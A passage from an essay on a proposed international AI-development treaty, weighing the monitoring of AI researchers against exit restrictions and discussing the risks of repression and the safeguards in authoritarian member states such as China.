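Monitoring interferes less with travel than an exit restriction does, but much more with daily life, because software on a researcher's computer records her work every day, even when she has no plans to go abroad. Monitoring could also spread beyond the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies. The main makers of chips and chipmaking equipment have around a million employees, and tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues would rather monitor chip companies than each of their employees, partly because it is cheaper.

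Monitoring researchers can also easily lead to controlling whether they leave. *Article IX* on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, a version of the same treaty, would let inspectors track former researchers' "employment status and whereabouts". The November 2025 text allows only checks on their employment. Officials who know where every researcher is will also know when one is about to board a plane, and may be reluctant to let her leave.

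Scher warns that governments could misuse several of his mechanisms for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. He considers whistleblowing channels fairly safe but thinks some other methods would need extremely careful design. Scher and colleagues reply to the broader charge of authoritarianism that the present race is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. If superintelligence is as close and as powerful as they think, this is a reason to prefer the treaty to the race, but it does not show that any particular form of monitoring is necessary.

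Safeguards may also work badly in a repressive country. The draft allows a researcher's own government to oversee her interviews with foreign inspectors, to prevent misconduct. An official in the room might protect her in a democracy, but in a dictatorship she might be too frightened to mention a secret project. China would be one of the two founding members, and it already requires some AI specialists to get permission to travel. The draft would forbid China to use such rules against whistleblowers, but Article VIII would also require it to prevent prohibited research, and it could cite that duty as a reason to keep all other specialists at home.

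Monitoring is a good substitute for exit restrictions while researchers live in member countries. Governments would need some monitoring anyway to find small experiments at home, and once they had it, a general travel ban would add little. But inspectors lose sight of researchers who move to a non-member country, and those researchers take with them experience that is hard to share from a distance. Monitoring at home is therefore not enough for the small group of people who have rare skills and a definite plan to join a forbidden project abroad. Court orders against individuals in this group, on the grounds of catastrophic risk discussed earlier, would restrict far fewer people than China's travel approvals do.

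Scher thinks AI systems may come to do most AI research within several years. If they do, the main concern will become models and chips instead of people who leave.
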